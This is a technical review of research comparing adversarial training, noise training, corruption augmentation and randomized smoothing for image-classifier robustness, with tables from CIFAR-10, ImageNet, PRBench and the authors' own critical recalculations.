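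For a linear classifier, the changes that cause errors form a cap of the ball, cut off by the flat decision boundary. Let v be the distance from the centre of the ball to a cap that contains a fraction ρ of its volume. An input passes if it is at least v from the boundary on the correct side. In d dimensions,

v ≈ ε · Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ) / √d

for any fixed ρ between 0 and ½, with Φ⁻¹ defined as before. At ρ = 0 an input must be at least ε from the boundary.

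The best linear classifier is the one for class means of length ‖μ‖₂ − v. As d grows, v shrinks towards zero, so the failure rate approaches the clean error rate of the best possible classifier. The gap between the two rates shrinks in proportion to 1/√d for every fixed ρ above zero, but stays constant when ρ = 0. Robey and colleagues call this a phase transition and prove a similar result for linear regression.

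For example, suppose ‖μ‖₂ = 3, the allowed change has length ε = 2, the classes are equally common, and the data has 3,072 dimensions, as in CIFAR-10.

| Requirement | Distance needed from the boundary | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the clean input | 0 | 0.13% |
| Correct on 99% of changes | 0.08 | 0.18% |
| Correct on all but one change in a million | 0.17 | 0.23% |
| Correct on every change | 2 | 15.9% |

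All four rows describe the same classifier. When the classes are equally common, the best linear classifier is the sign of x · μ for every ρ, so relaxing the requirement changes only which inputs count as failures. An attacker who can move inputs by 2 defeats this classifier on 15.9% of them, including nearly all the failures that the more lenient tests leave out.

The penalty disappears because the requirement becomes very easy to meet. A random change of length 2 in 3,072 dimensions moves an input only about 0.04 towards the boundary, so an input can be very close to the boundary and still survive nearly all such changes. An attacker can move it the full 2. Under the cap bound that Sutton and colleagues use, guaranteeing even half that distance would require ρ to be below 10^(−192). A guarantee that covers 99.9999% of random changes is useful if the changes really are random, but it offers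 almost no protection against someone who chooses them.

Robey and colleagues also compare how many training examples the two kinds of robustness require. They construct a family of classifiers whose errors lie in tiny regions, which together cover at most a fraction ρ₀ of the changes around any input. A learner that may ignore a fraction ρ₀ of the changes never has to tell these classifiers apart. A learner that must handle every change does, and the number of examples it needs grows in proportion to log₂(1/ρ₀), which is about 20 when ρ₀ is one in a million. The family was constructed to prove that such a gap is possible, so the result doesn't estimate the gap for neural networks.

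### What the CIFAR-10 comparison shows

Robey and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a standard image network. They drew the noise uniformly from the ℓ∞ box with ε = 8/255. The last column below shows their main measure, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly on at least 99 of 100 random draws of the noise.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Noise accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Correct on 99% of draws |
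|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.38% | 91.31% | 1.25% | 79.17% |
| Random augmentation | 94.21% | 91.15% | 1.08% | 79.19% |
| Tilted loss | 93.19% | 89.95% | 8.93% | 76.46% |
| L^q norm | 85.07% | 84.41% | 3.24% | 74.76% |
| CVaR | 93.82% | 93.77% | 0.71% | 88.55% |
| PGD | 84.38% | 84.15% | 47.07% | 82.32% |

The CVaR model loses almost no accuracy under random noise, and it beats the best of the competing methods on the main measure by 5.65 points. But its accuracy under PGD attack is only 0.71%, lower than the standard model's. Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by about ten points, but the adversarially trained model also loses almost no accuracy when noise is added.

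On CIFAR-10, the network trained with random augmentation handles noise slightly worse than a standard network. This is odd, because training on the same noise used in testing should help. Robey and colleagues describe the baseline only as standard training "on randomly perturbed instances" and don't give the type or size of the perturbations. The CIFAR-10 network behaves as if its training noise was very small or of a different kind from the test noise. On MNIST, the baseline improved noise accuracy from 98.82% to 99.13%.

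It is also unclear what the CVaR row measures, because Robey and colleagues don't report which value of ρ produced the tables. They selected ρ from a list of values between 0.01 and 4, and found that larger values tended to do better on their main measure. They suggest that training may have been unstable at small ρ.

A "worst fraction" above 1 has no meaning. With ρ = 2, the share of losses above the threshold is at most 1, so step 2 lowers the threshold by at least 0.5 every time. Cross-entropy is never negative, so once the threshold drops below zero, every draw's loss is above it. Step 4 then uses the average gradient over all 20 draws, divided by ρ, which is the same as noise training with 20 draws per image and a smaller step size.

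If the reported model used ρ of 1 or more, the table compares well-executed noise training with a weak version of the same method. The figures fit that reading because they show excellent noise accuracy and no adversarial accuracy. But the algorithm can move away from the average. When Robey and colleagues tried progressively lower values of ρ, adversarial accuracy rose and clean accuracy fell, as the theory predicts.

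Results on the other datasets weaken the case for a compromise. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, PGD training, which is full worst-case training, had clean accuracy 0.16 points below CVaR's (99.16% against 99.32%). Its noise accuracy was 99.10% against 99.25%, and its adversarial accuracy was 94.45% against 26.03%. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, CVaR had 95.00% clean and 3.11% adversarial accuracy, while the best adversarial-training variant tested had 93.85% and 51.98%.

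### When nobody knows the noise distribution

Every objective so far requires someone to choose P, and a model can do well under uniform noise but badly under the noise of a real camera. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, propose measuring accuracy under the worst distribution in a set of plausible ones. For one input, the measure is

min over Q in 𝒬 of P over δ ∼ Q of ( the prediction on x + δ is correct )

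where every distribution in the set 𝒬 produces only changes in the perturbation set. (Strictly, the minimum is an infimum, because no single distribution may attain it.)

This measure is at least as high as adversarial accuracy and no higher than the accuracy under any distribution in 𝒬. If 𝒬 includes distributions that put all their probability on a single change, it equals adversarial accuracy, for the same reason that a maximum over points equals a maximum over distributions. Wang and colleagues also prove that the measure is lower or equal when the noise may depend on the input.

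To find a bad distribution, Wang and colleagues train a small neural network that takes an image and outputs the settings of a Gaussian mixture, a blend of several bell-shaped distributions. They train it to reduce the gap between the classifier's score for the correct label and its highest score for any other label. The method draws changes from the mixture at low resolution, enlarges them to the size of the image and keeps them within the limit. They report that this method gave lower accuracy estimates than the usual noise distributions across three image datasets and four network architectures.

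They call the estimate conservative, which is correct in comparison with a fixed uniform or Gaussian distribution. But it can overestimate the minimum, because the optimiser finds one bad distribution and may miss a worse one, just as an attack may miss the worst change. The estimate also depends heavily on the set 𝒬. A very narrow mixture component centred on an adversarial example is practically an attack, so the measure differs from adversarial accuracy only to the extent that the set, or the small network, excludes such components.

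Non-parametric probabilistic robustness is a way of testing models, but the same idea could be used to train them, by minimising the highest average loss over the distributions in 𝒬. This would be noise training if 𝒬 contained one distribution and adversarial training if it contained them all.

### Adversarial searches aimed at random noise

Two recent training methods start with an adversarial search and modify it to improve robustness to random perturbations.

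The first is AT-PR, from *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness* (2025). *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) describes it as replacing the search for the highest loss with a heuristic, gradient-based search near the decision boundary for the widest peak in the loss. A random perturbation is more likely to land in a wide region of errors than in a narrow one, even if the loss is higher in the narrow one.

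Their own method, probabilistic adversarial training, has a more elaborate justification. It begins with a lower bound on the probability that a prediction stays correct under random noise. They express the bound through the distance between two probability distributions, one concentrated near the original image and one concentrated where the loss is high. Their appendix shows that the terms reduce to something much simpler:

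P(error under noise) ≤ (average loss under noise) / (smallest loss at any error)

When the classifier makes an error, the correct label has a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least 0.69. An average loss of 0.05 under noise therefore limits the error probability to about 7%. Zhang and colleagues treat the denominator of this bound as a constant, so the way to improve the bound is to reduce the average loss under noise, which is the objective of noise training.

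The adversarial part comes from how the method estimates the gradient. In its ideal form, it has two steps:

1. Draw altered images from a distribution that favours both closeness to the original and high loss. Its density is the noise density multiplied by exp(c · ℓ), where c sets the strength of the attack.
2. Give each altered image an importance weight proportional to exp(−c · ℓ), so that those with higher losses count for less in the update.

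The two exponentials cancel. Theorem 5 in the paper proves that the estimated gradient converges to the gradient of the average loss under the original noise as the number of altered images per original grows. The ideal method would therefore carry out an attack and then undo its effect, while drawing Gaussian noise directly would give the same gradient without the attack.

The practical method instead makes one altered image per original and spreads the importance weights over a batch of 256 different images. With the full attack strength, c = 0.42, those weights would give the hardest images almost no influence, so Zhang and colleagues replace c with a much smaller number, β = 0.001. An image with a loss of 5 then gets 99.5% of the weight of an image with a loss of 0, so the weights are almost uniform and no longer cancel the effect of the attack.

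Zhang and colleagues also analyse this version. If the sampling were exact, its update would follow the gradient of a tilted loss with t = c − β = 0.419, on slightly reweighted data. Removing the importance weights would give t = 0.42. On the ten losses above, both tilted losses are 0.374, compared with an average of 0.29. Zhang and colleagues also show that the bound on error probability is tightest at t = 0, so moving from noise training to the tilted loss weakens the guarantee.

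The sampling is also far from exact. The method uses Langevin dynamics, which alternates gradient steps with random noise. At the step size used, 0.3, correct sampling requires noise with a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.3), or about 0.77, in every pixel value, but the experiments used 0.001. With so little noise, the procedure is practically an ordinary attack that starts from a random image and raises the loss, with a penalty on squared distance from the original instead of a fixed limit per pixel.

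The results below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last two columns give probabilistic robustness to noise at scales of 0.1 and 0.2, estimated from 100 draws per image. These values exceed clean accuracy, so they must cover only images that the network classifies correctly without noise.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Robustness at 0.1 | Robustness at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
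| Standard | 93.75% | 0.00% | 49.82% | 16.36% |
| PGD | 82.00% | 45.80% | 95.26% | 77.03% |
| AT-PR | 80.33% | 40.58% | 95.25% | 78.22% |
| Probabilistic adversarial training | 82.44% | 32.53% | 95.53% | 80.62% |
| The same, without importance weights | 82.96% | 32.15% | 94.86% | 79.81% |

In the main comparison by Zhang and colleagues, probabilistic adversarial training had higher probabilistic robustness than the eight other methods at every noise level, with both networks and on both datasets. Its lead over PGD training was small for the weaker noise and larger for the stronger. On CIFAR-100, a wide ResNet trained this way scored 67.12% at the 0.2 noise level, compared with 58.99% after PGD training. In every setting, the gain came with lower accuracy under PGD attacks.

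The new method may have lost adversarial accuracy because it trained on a different kind of attack from the one used in the test. The PGD baseline trained on the same kind as the test, with the same ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute the loss to the importance weights, which reduce the influence of extreme examples, but in their own comparison the version without the weights is just as vulnerable.

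The main comparison includes standard training, AT-PR and six established forms of adversarial training, but no noise-trained model and no CVaR model. This is a serious gap, since the theory behind AT-PR leads to noise training and the test measures resistance to noise. The table shows that AT-PR handles noise better than the six established forms, but not whether its adversarial search improves on training directly on noise at scales of 0.1 to 0.2.

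The smaller differences are also hard to trust because Zhang and colleagues give no random seeds, repeated runs or error bars. Adding the importance weights helped in most settings, by as much as 3.1 points at the highest noise level for the wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, but on the same dataset the ResNet-18 fell from 59.83% to 59.78%. Adding them to PGD training raised probabilistic robustness at the highest noise level in three of four settings and lowered it in the other.

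One result suggests that chance may have a large effect. When Zhang and colleagues added the importance weights to FGSM training for the wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 0.00% to 42.63%, but in the other three settings it stayed at practically zero. If those runs also used β = 0.001, the weights barely differed from uniform and are unlikely to have caused such a change. FGSM training sometimes yields a robust network and sometimes fails completely, so a second run without the weights might have produced the same increase.

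A noise-trained baseline would have required little extra compute, because noise training needs no search steps. Probabilistic adversarial training takes 100 gradient steps to alter each batch, ten times as many as the PGD baseline, and a full run of 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 takes nearly 12 hours on one GPU.

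## What experiments find on attacks, random noise and image corruptions

Researchers have compared noise training with adversarial training since they first trained networks on FGSM examples. The earliest comparisons clearly showed that random noise of the same size could not replace the attack in training. Later ones also measured accuracy under random noise and natural damage to images, such as snow or rain, where adversarial training has a much smaller lead and sometimes none.

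### Two early controls

When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on FGSM examples of MNIST digits, they trained two more networks on random noise as controls. One control added either +ε or −ε to each pixel at random. The other used uniform noise. Under FGSM attack the networks did as follows:

| Training | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No altered images | 89.4% | 97.6% |
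| Random +ε or −ε | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Uniform noise | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| FGSM examples | 17.9% | 81.4% |

The +ε or −ε control is the more informative one because FGSM also moves each pixel by +ε or −ε, so the two changes are equally large and differ only in their pattern of signs. Training on signs taken from the gradient cut the error rate by 71.5 points, while training on random signs cut it by 3.2. With only one network per control, the 3.2-point drop could be chance.

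*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) made the same comparison on ImageNet with Inception v3, a much larger network. One kind of noise again used random signs. In the other, each pixel's change came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of ε/2, cut off at ±ε. The table gives accuracy under FGSM at three attack strengths, which are in units of 1/255.

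| Training | Clean accuracy | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No altered images | 76.8% | 40.7% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| Random signs | 76.5% | 38.8% | 35.0% | 32.7% |
| Normal noise | 76.6% | 38.3% | 34.4% | 31.8% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 76.3% | 72.9% | 76.2% | 72.2% |
| FGSM | 74.9% | 79.3% | 85.3% | 83.2% |

Both noise-trained networks were slightly easier to attack than the network trained without altered images. The gap is larger than the margin of error from the choice of test images, which is about 0.4 points with 50,000 images, but it could still come from differences between training runs.

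The apparent best result, in the last row, is an artefact. The FGSM-trained network was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, which should never happen with a real attack. Kurakin and colleagues call this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its change to the image, and the change is simple and predictable enough that a network can learn to recognise it and infer the label. The effect disappeared when the attack aimed at the network's least likely class, because that attack doesn't use the true label.

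Even the least-likely-class network resisted only single-step attacks. When Kurakin and colleagues repeated small steps towards the least likely class at ε = 8, its accuracy was 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for a network with standard training. Under repeated FGSM steps, its accuracy was 23.5%, lower than the standard network's 26.4%.

In these early controls, random noise failed as a defense even against a weak attack, so a stronger attack could hardly have improved its results. Both tables show a large advantage for adversarial training, but only against one-step attacks. Measuring the real size of that advantage requires training with PGD and testing with an attack at least as strong.

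### The PRBench comparison

*PRBench*, in which Zhang and colleagues compared 229 trained models, does both. The benchmark covers seven image datasets, from MNIST to a 50-class subset of ImageNet, and ten network architectures. Its training methods fall into four groups:

- standard training;
- six forms of adversarial training, including plain PGD;
- noise training with uniform, Gaussian or Laplace noise, and CVaR training with 20 uniform draws per image;
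- AT-PR, the search for wide regions of error near the decision boundary.

For CIFAR-10, every method limited perturbations to 8/255, or about 0.03. PGD took ten steps of 2/255. The tests included PGD with ten and twenty steps, the Carlini–Wagner attack and AutoAttack. The noise tests applied 100 random perturbations to each test image at a radius of 0.03 and at three larger radii, up to 0.12. The results below are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with uniform test noise.

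| Training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack | Robustness to noise at 0.03 | Robustness to noise at 0.12 | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.05% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 3 |
| CVaR | 89.91% | 33.45% | 0.0% | 98.67% | 68.27% | 61 |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 46.53% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 95.46% | 160 |
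| PGD | 83.83% | 49.46% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 30 |

Adversarial training beats random noise against attacks by as wide a margin as in 2014. Under AutoAttack, a model trained with uniform noise has 0% accuracy, while one trained with PGD has 46.34%. The other five forms of adversarial training score between 44.8% and 49.1%, so the advantage doesn't depend on the details of PGD.

The CVaR row shows why testing with one attack isn't enough. That network keeps a third of its accuracy under 20-step PGD, but the 20-step Carlini–Wagner attack reduces it to 0.0%. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack because of this kind of false reassurance. In Robey and colleagues' own CIFAR-10 results, CVaR training left only 0.71% accuracy under PGD, so the two implementations evidently produced quite different networks.

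CVaR takes twice as long per epoch as PGD, even though it uses random draws instead of a search. AT-PR is slower still, taking over fifty times as long as standard training.

### Is robustness to noise free?

In the benchmark's random-noise tests, all six forms of adversarial training scored above 99% at radius 0.03 and far above the noise-trained network at 0.12. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training also makes networks robust to random noise, but that training on random noise does not make them robust to attacks. They suggest there may be little practical need for separate training methods aimed at random noise.

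PRBench divides its noise scores by the number of test images that the network classifies correctly when clean, but divides its attack scores by the number of all test images. A clean image that the PGD-trained network misclassifies therefore lowers its AutoAttack score but doesn't affect its noise score. That network misclassifies 16% of clean images, compared with 6% for the noise-trained network.

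Write A for clean accuracy and R for the benchmark's noise score. Noise accuracy over all test images is then

A · R + (1 − A) · S

where S is the chance that a noisy copy is classified correctly when the clean image is not. PRBench doesn't report S. The product A · R is the share of noisy copies that are correct and come from images that were also correct when clean, so it is a lower limit on noise accuracy. It should be a close one at small radii. In Robey and colleagues' tests, for example, noise at 8/255 lowered the accuracy of the PGD-trained network by only about 0.2 points, which leaves little room for noise to correct mistakes.

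Multiplying the published figures gives this picture for uniform test noise:

| Training | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.6% | 72.3% | 58.5% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 93.3% | 85.6% | 77.5% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 92.8% | 89.8% | 86.0% | 79.6% |
| CVaR | 88.7% | 78.9% | 70.7% | 61.4% |
| AT-PR | 86.1% | 84.7% | 83.8% | 82.4% |
| PGD | 83.5% | 82.1% | 81.0% | 79.5% |

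At the radius used in training, the order reverses. Uniform noise training leads PGD training by almost ten points, and even standard training leads it by nine. To match uniform noise training, the PGD-trained network would have to correctly classify noisy copies of about 60% of the images it misclassifies when clean, which seems unlikely because noise barely changes its predictions.

PGD training overtakes uniform noise training at a noise level between 0.08 and 0.10, and leads it by 13 points at 0.12. This is a real advantage, because neither network was trained on noise that strong. The PGD-trained network resists changes well outside the box it was trained on. But an engineer who expected noise at 0.12 would train on it, and the benchmark includes no network trained that way.

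The Gaussian-trained network has a clean accuracy of 93.32%, beats PGD by five to nine points up to a radius of 0.10, and practically ties with it at 0.12. Its training noise was probably stronger than uniform noise at the same nominal radius. In the tests, Gaussian noise at 0.10 did slightly more damage than uniform noise at 0.12 to every network for which the benchmark reports both. If the same holds in training, much of the improvement over uniform noise training may come from stronger noise, which lowers clean accuracy by less than one point.

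With Gaussian noise in the test as well, the products for Gaussian training are 86.1% at 0.08, 77.8% at 0.10 and 65.8% at 0.12, compared with 81.0%, 79.2% and 76.7% for PGD. PGD's advantage at the largest value is therefore greater when the test noise is harsher.

The results also depend on the architecture. PRBench includes five vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches, all pre-trained before robustness training. In four of the five, uniform noise training has the higher product at every radius, including 0.12. For the largest, ViT-L, the figures at 0.12 are 89.1% after noise training, 86.7% after standard training and 85.6% after PGD. Under AutoAttack, the noise-trained and standard ViT-L networks both score 0.0%, while the PGD-trained one scores 43.05%.

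Zhang and colleagues leave out images that the network misclassifies when clean. They describe the code behind Robey and colleagues' results as inconsistent because it includes these images, and they argue that being "robustly wrong" is not meaningful robustness. But the noise score already compares each prediction with the true label, so an image that stays wrong scores zero, and leaving it out removes a failure from the count. One of the papers they cite in support states that for such an image "the robustness should be 0", which supports keeping the image in.

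The same correction changes the scores on their stricter measure, the share of images that survive at least 99% of the noise draws at radius 0.03. The published scores are 89.82% for standard training, 94.9% for uniform noise and 98.01% for PGD. Over all test images they become 85.2%, 89.4% and 82.2%, which puts PGD last. Robey and colleagues, who counted all images, found PGD about three points ahead of standard training, so the order of those two seems to depend on how well the standard network is trained.

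The published score is useful for judging how far a correct answer can be trusted once noise is added, and adversarial training does very well on it. The corrected figures are better for judging which method classifies the most noisy images correctly. On those figures, adversarial training lowers accuracy by roughly ten points at low noise. It raises accuracy only when the noise is much stronger than any used in training, and even then not for every architecture.

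### A wider gap between training and test images

PRBench also compares each network's robustness on its training images with its robustness on test images. At radius 0.03, the noise score falls by 4.8 points from training to test images after uniform noise training and by 11.4 points after PGD. PGD-trained networks lose even more under attack, where accuracy is 25 points lower on test images. (Noise-trained networks have almost no such gap, but only because their accuracy under attack is near zero on both sets.)

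Zhang and colleagues explain the difference through algorithmic stability, which measures how much a trained model changes when one training example is replaced. Averaging a smooth loss over noise keeps it smooth, but taking the maximum doesn't, because the gradient with respect to the weights can jump when a different perturbation becomes the worst one. Two training runs that differ in a single example can then produce models that differ more, and the upper bound on the gap between training and test loss gains an extra term.

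The mechanism is plausible, but the bound can't account for the size of the gap. The extra term stays positive even when ε is zero and adversarial training is identical to standard training, so it can't be measuring only the effect of the attack.

Zhang and colleagues also combine seven measures into one equally weighted score, on which adversarial training ranks first. Two of the seven are noise scores that leave out misclassified images, and two more are gaps between training and test results. A noise-trained network gets full credit for its small gap under attack, even though the gap is small only because the network isn't robust on the training images either. The ranking is therefore little help in choosing a method, and the results on the separate measures are much more useful.

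### Can noise inside the network replace the attack?

Arous, López-Lopera and colleagues (2023), in *May the Noise be with you*, make the opposite claim to PRBench's, that a network can gain "empirically similar robustness" to adversarial training without seeing a single adversarial example. Their method puts the noise inside the network instead of on the image. It works as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the values that the first layer computes, before the activation function.
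2. Carry the mean and variance of those values through the remaining layers by formula, treating the values after each ReLU as Gaussian again.
3. Compute the loss from the means and variances of the final outputs, and update the weights.
4. Remove the noise when the trained network makes predictions.

Because step 2 uses formulas, the method needs no random draws. If k is the correct label and Yᵢ is the noisy output for label i, the loss is

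mean squared error − average over i ≠ k of P(Yₖ > Yᵢ)

The first term compares the mean outputs with their targets, and the second raises the probability that the correct output stays higher than each of the others under noise. The published formula for this probability swaps the two means, which would favour wrong predictions. Both terms are averages over the noise, so the method is a form of noise training and does not search for a worst case.

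Arous and colleagues state that the output variances depend only on σ and not on the weights, which raises doubt about how much effect the noise has. In an actual network, a layer that adds up independent noisy values with weights wᵢ turns a variance of σ² into σ²Σwᵢ². Noise training constrains the weights through this dependence, which is also the source of the slope penalty that Bishop derived. If the variance does not depend on the weights, the loss mainly favours a larger gap between the mean outputs. However, the paper's gradient formula for the last layer lets the variance change with the weights, so it is unclear which version they ran.

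There is little evidence on performance against attacks. The experiments used small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and attacked them with PGD, but the number of steps is not reported. Accuracy under attack rose with σ on both datasets, but the charts compare these networks only with an undefended one. The experiments did not include AutoAttack, and no test compared these networks directly with an adversarially trained one under attack.

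They do compare their method with adversarial training on clean MNIST accuracy, which falls as σ rises in their method and as ε rises in adversarial training. They say this experiment is not meant as a quantitative comparison. Two methods that both lower clean accuracy to gain robustness can differ widely in how much they gain. In PRBench, for instance, CVaR training lowers clean accuracy by five points with no gain in robustness under AutoAttack.

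Arous and colleagues also let training adjust σ, expecting that it might fall to zero. It fell from 1.9 to 0.7 and stayed there. This has a simple explanation that doesn't involve robustness. When the mean output is higher for the wrong label than for the correct one, more noise raises the probability that the correct label's output will be higher, so some noise lowers the loss on examples the network gets wrong.

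Supporting the claim of similar robustness would require a comparison with a PGD-trained network of the same design, using AutoAttack. Until someone runs that test, the PRBench figures are the better guide to how well noise training protects against attacks, although they cover noise added to the input rather than to the first layer.

### Snow, rain and other corruptions

Cameras and weather damage images in ways that neither pixel noise nor attacks resemble. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (2025) uses a benchmark of 19 such corruptions, each at five severities, and defines robustness as

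E over c ∼ C of P( the prediction on c(x) is correct )

where C is the set of corruptions and the probability runs over the test images. This measure is an average, so it might seem to favour training on averages. But a corruption in the test need not resemble anything used in training, and then neither objective matches the test. Heavy rain changes many pixel values by far more than 8/255, so a low maximum loss over the ℓ∞ box guarantees nothing about rain.

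*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes data augmentation as a dominant approach to image corruptions that consistently helps. AugMix, a well-known example, mixes several random image operations. *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026) reports that even small amounts of noise in the training images help convolutional networks in noisy conditions, though accuracy falls at higher intensities. This benefit doesn't extend to attacks. *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification* (2025) states that AugMix alone does not resist adversarial examples, and that adversarial training alone does not guarantee robustness to natural variation.

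These works mostly compare different sets of changes. To isolate the choice between average and maximum, an experiment has to keep the set fixed and vary only how training picks from it. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, did this for weather on traffic signs. They used a generator G(x, z), a neural network that takes a clean image x and a code z and returns the image with snow or rain on it. Different codes give different weather, and a severity setting limits the allowed codes. The full objective is

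minimise over θ the quantity E[ max over z of ℓ(G(x, z), y) ]

They trained a small convolutional network with three versions of the inner problem. The first draws one random code, which makes it random augmentation. The second draws ten codes and keeps the one with the highest loss, and the third runs ten steps of PGD on the code. They compared these with standard training, AugMix and ordinary adversarial training on pixels at 8/255. Every method except standard training added the loss on the altered image to the loss on the clean one.

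The table gives accuracy at the highest of five test severities, averaged over five training runs. The three methods that use a generator were trained on codes of the same severity.

| Training | Snow | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | below 70% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, on pixels | below 70% | 54.0% |
| AugMix | about 55% | 29.7% |
| One random code | 76.1% | 59.2% |
| Worst of ten random codes | 76.2% | 59.5% |
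| PGD on the code | 75.8% | 62.8% |

Adversarial training on pixels did not solve the problem of weather, and in rain it did almost four points worse than standard training. Training on generated weather did better than all three alternatives, but the comparison is uneven because the generator had learned what snow and rain look like, and the other methods lacked that information. AugMix also ran without its usual consistency loss, so its 29.7% may understate how well it can do.

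The last three rows are directly comparable. For snow, the random code and PGD differ by 0.3 points. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval for that difference from 1.3 points in PGD's favour to 1.9 points in favour of random codes, so any real advantage is small. Training on the average perturbation worked as well as training on the worst one here, probably because the search runs over a code instead of thousands of separate pixel values. Random draws can cover the space of codes much better than the space of pixel values, as they can with rotations and shifts.

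In rain, adversarial training with PGD did better than training with random codes. Both methods did best when trained at severity 2, and at the highest test severity PGD then reached 70.2% and random codes 66.1%. The confidence interval for the difference is 1.0 to 7.2 points. This difference is statistically significant in the paper's own test, although the abstract says that random codes match PGD without a significant drop. The interval somewhat favors both methods because it uses the training severity that gave each its best test result.

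Changing the training severity mattered more than changing the objective. Moving from severity 5 to severity 2 raised accuracy in heavy rain by 6.9 points for random codes and by 7.4 points for PGD, about twice the gap between the two methods. Severity 5 was still better for heavy snow. Surprisingly, milder training rain prepared the network better for the heaviest rain, and Martínez-Martínez and colleagues conclude only that the best severity depends on the corruption. The generator may draw heavy rain less realistically, in which case searching harder for the worst case would train the network on the generator's errors.

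They also tried starting PGD from the worst of ten random codes, which takes more computation than either method alone. After training at severity 5, this combination reached 60.1% at the highest rain severity, compared with 62.8% for PGD alone. At low and moderate severities, all these methods performed similarly, and there they recommend the single random code, which needs one call to the generator per image and no search.

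## Averaging over noise at prediction time as well as in training

In PRBench, networks trained on noisy images had zero accuracy under AutoAttack. Yet such a network can be the basis of a mathematical guarantee against every small attack if the prediction also averages over noise. This method, called randomized smoothing, classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. Earlier guarantees for it were weaker than necessary. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved the best possible guarantee for Gaussian noise and ℓ2 changes.

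### From a vote to a radius

Let f be an ordinary classifier, the base classifier, and let η be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every input value. The smoothed classifier g is

g(x) = the label c with the largest P over η of ( f(x + η) = c )

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling. Their full procedure is:

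1. Train f on images with Gaussian noise of the same σ, which is noise training.
2. For a test image, classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common label.
3. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many receive that label.
4. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound p on the label's true probability, at 99.9% confidence.
5. If p is above one half, return the label and the radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

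No change with an ℓ2 length below R can alter the label that g returns. If σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, then Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. (A more general formula, ½σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), also uses an upper bound q on the probability of the runner-up label. Setting q = 1 − p gives the simpler one.)

The confidence bound makes the result depend on the number of copies. If 90% of the copies receive the winning label, p is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.63 with 100,000 copies, but p is only about 0.775 and the radius 0.38 with 100 copies. Even a unanimous vote has a limited radius, because rare errors that would shorten it may not have appeared in the sample. With 100,000 unanimous copies the radius is 3.8σ, and reaching 5σ would take about 24 million.

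The 99.9% confidence applies to each image separately, so for any one image the procedure has at most a one in a thousand chance of returning a radius within which g is not robust.

On a single graphics card, certifying one image took 15 seconds for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. *RRISE* (2026) puts the total for the 50,000 ImageNet validation images at more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Predicting without a radius is much faster. It took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet with 100 noisy copies, although the procedure abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

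An attacker can exploit those abstentions with a change slightly shorter than R. The change can't make another label win, but it can bring the vote close to even, and a system that counts a limited number of copies will then often abstain.

### Why the vote cannot change within the radius

If an attacker moves the input from x to x + δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it, and most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. We know only that f gives the winning label to a share p of the old cloud. In the proof, we therefore find the classifier with that property whose vote for the winning label falls most after the move.

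Such a classifier has a share 1 − p of the old cloud in which to place its errors, and it does most damage by placing them where the new cloud is densest relative to the old one. For Gaussian noise, that ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst arrangement therefore puts all the errors beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at distance σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from x. After the move, the winning label still has a probability of

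Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ )

where Φ(z) is the share of the standard bell curve to the left of z. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, a change of length 0.3 leaves the label at least 75% of the vote. The share reaches one half when the length of δ is R. As *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out, the bound holds for any network architecture and any input.

The radius can't be made larger without knowing more about f than its vote shares at x. For any change to x longer than the radius, Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier that has the same vote shares at x but whose majority vote flips under that change.

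Ford and colleagues used this formula, with an error rate of 1 − p, to predict the distance from an image to its nearest error. The formula gives a lower limit on that distance for the majority vote, but only a prediction for a single network, where PGD sometimes found errors ten times closer than predicted.

Smoothing doesn't change a linear classifier's predictions, because more than half of the noisy copies of an input fall on the same side of the flat boundary as the input itself. Apart from sampling error, the certified radius equals the input's distance to the boundary, as in the earlier calculation for the 10,000-feature classifier.

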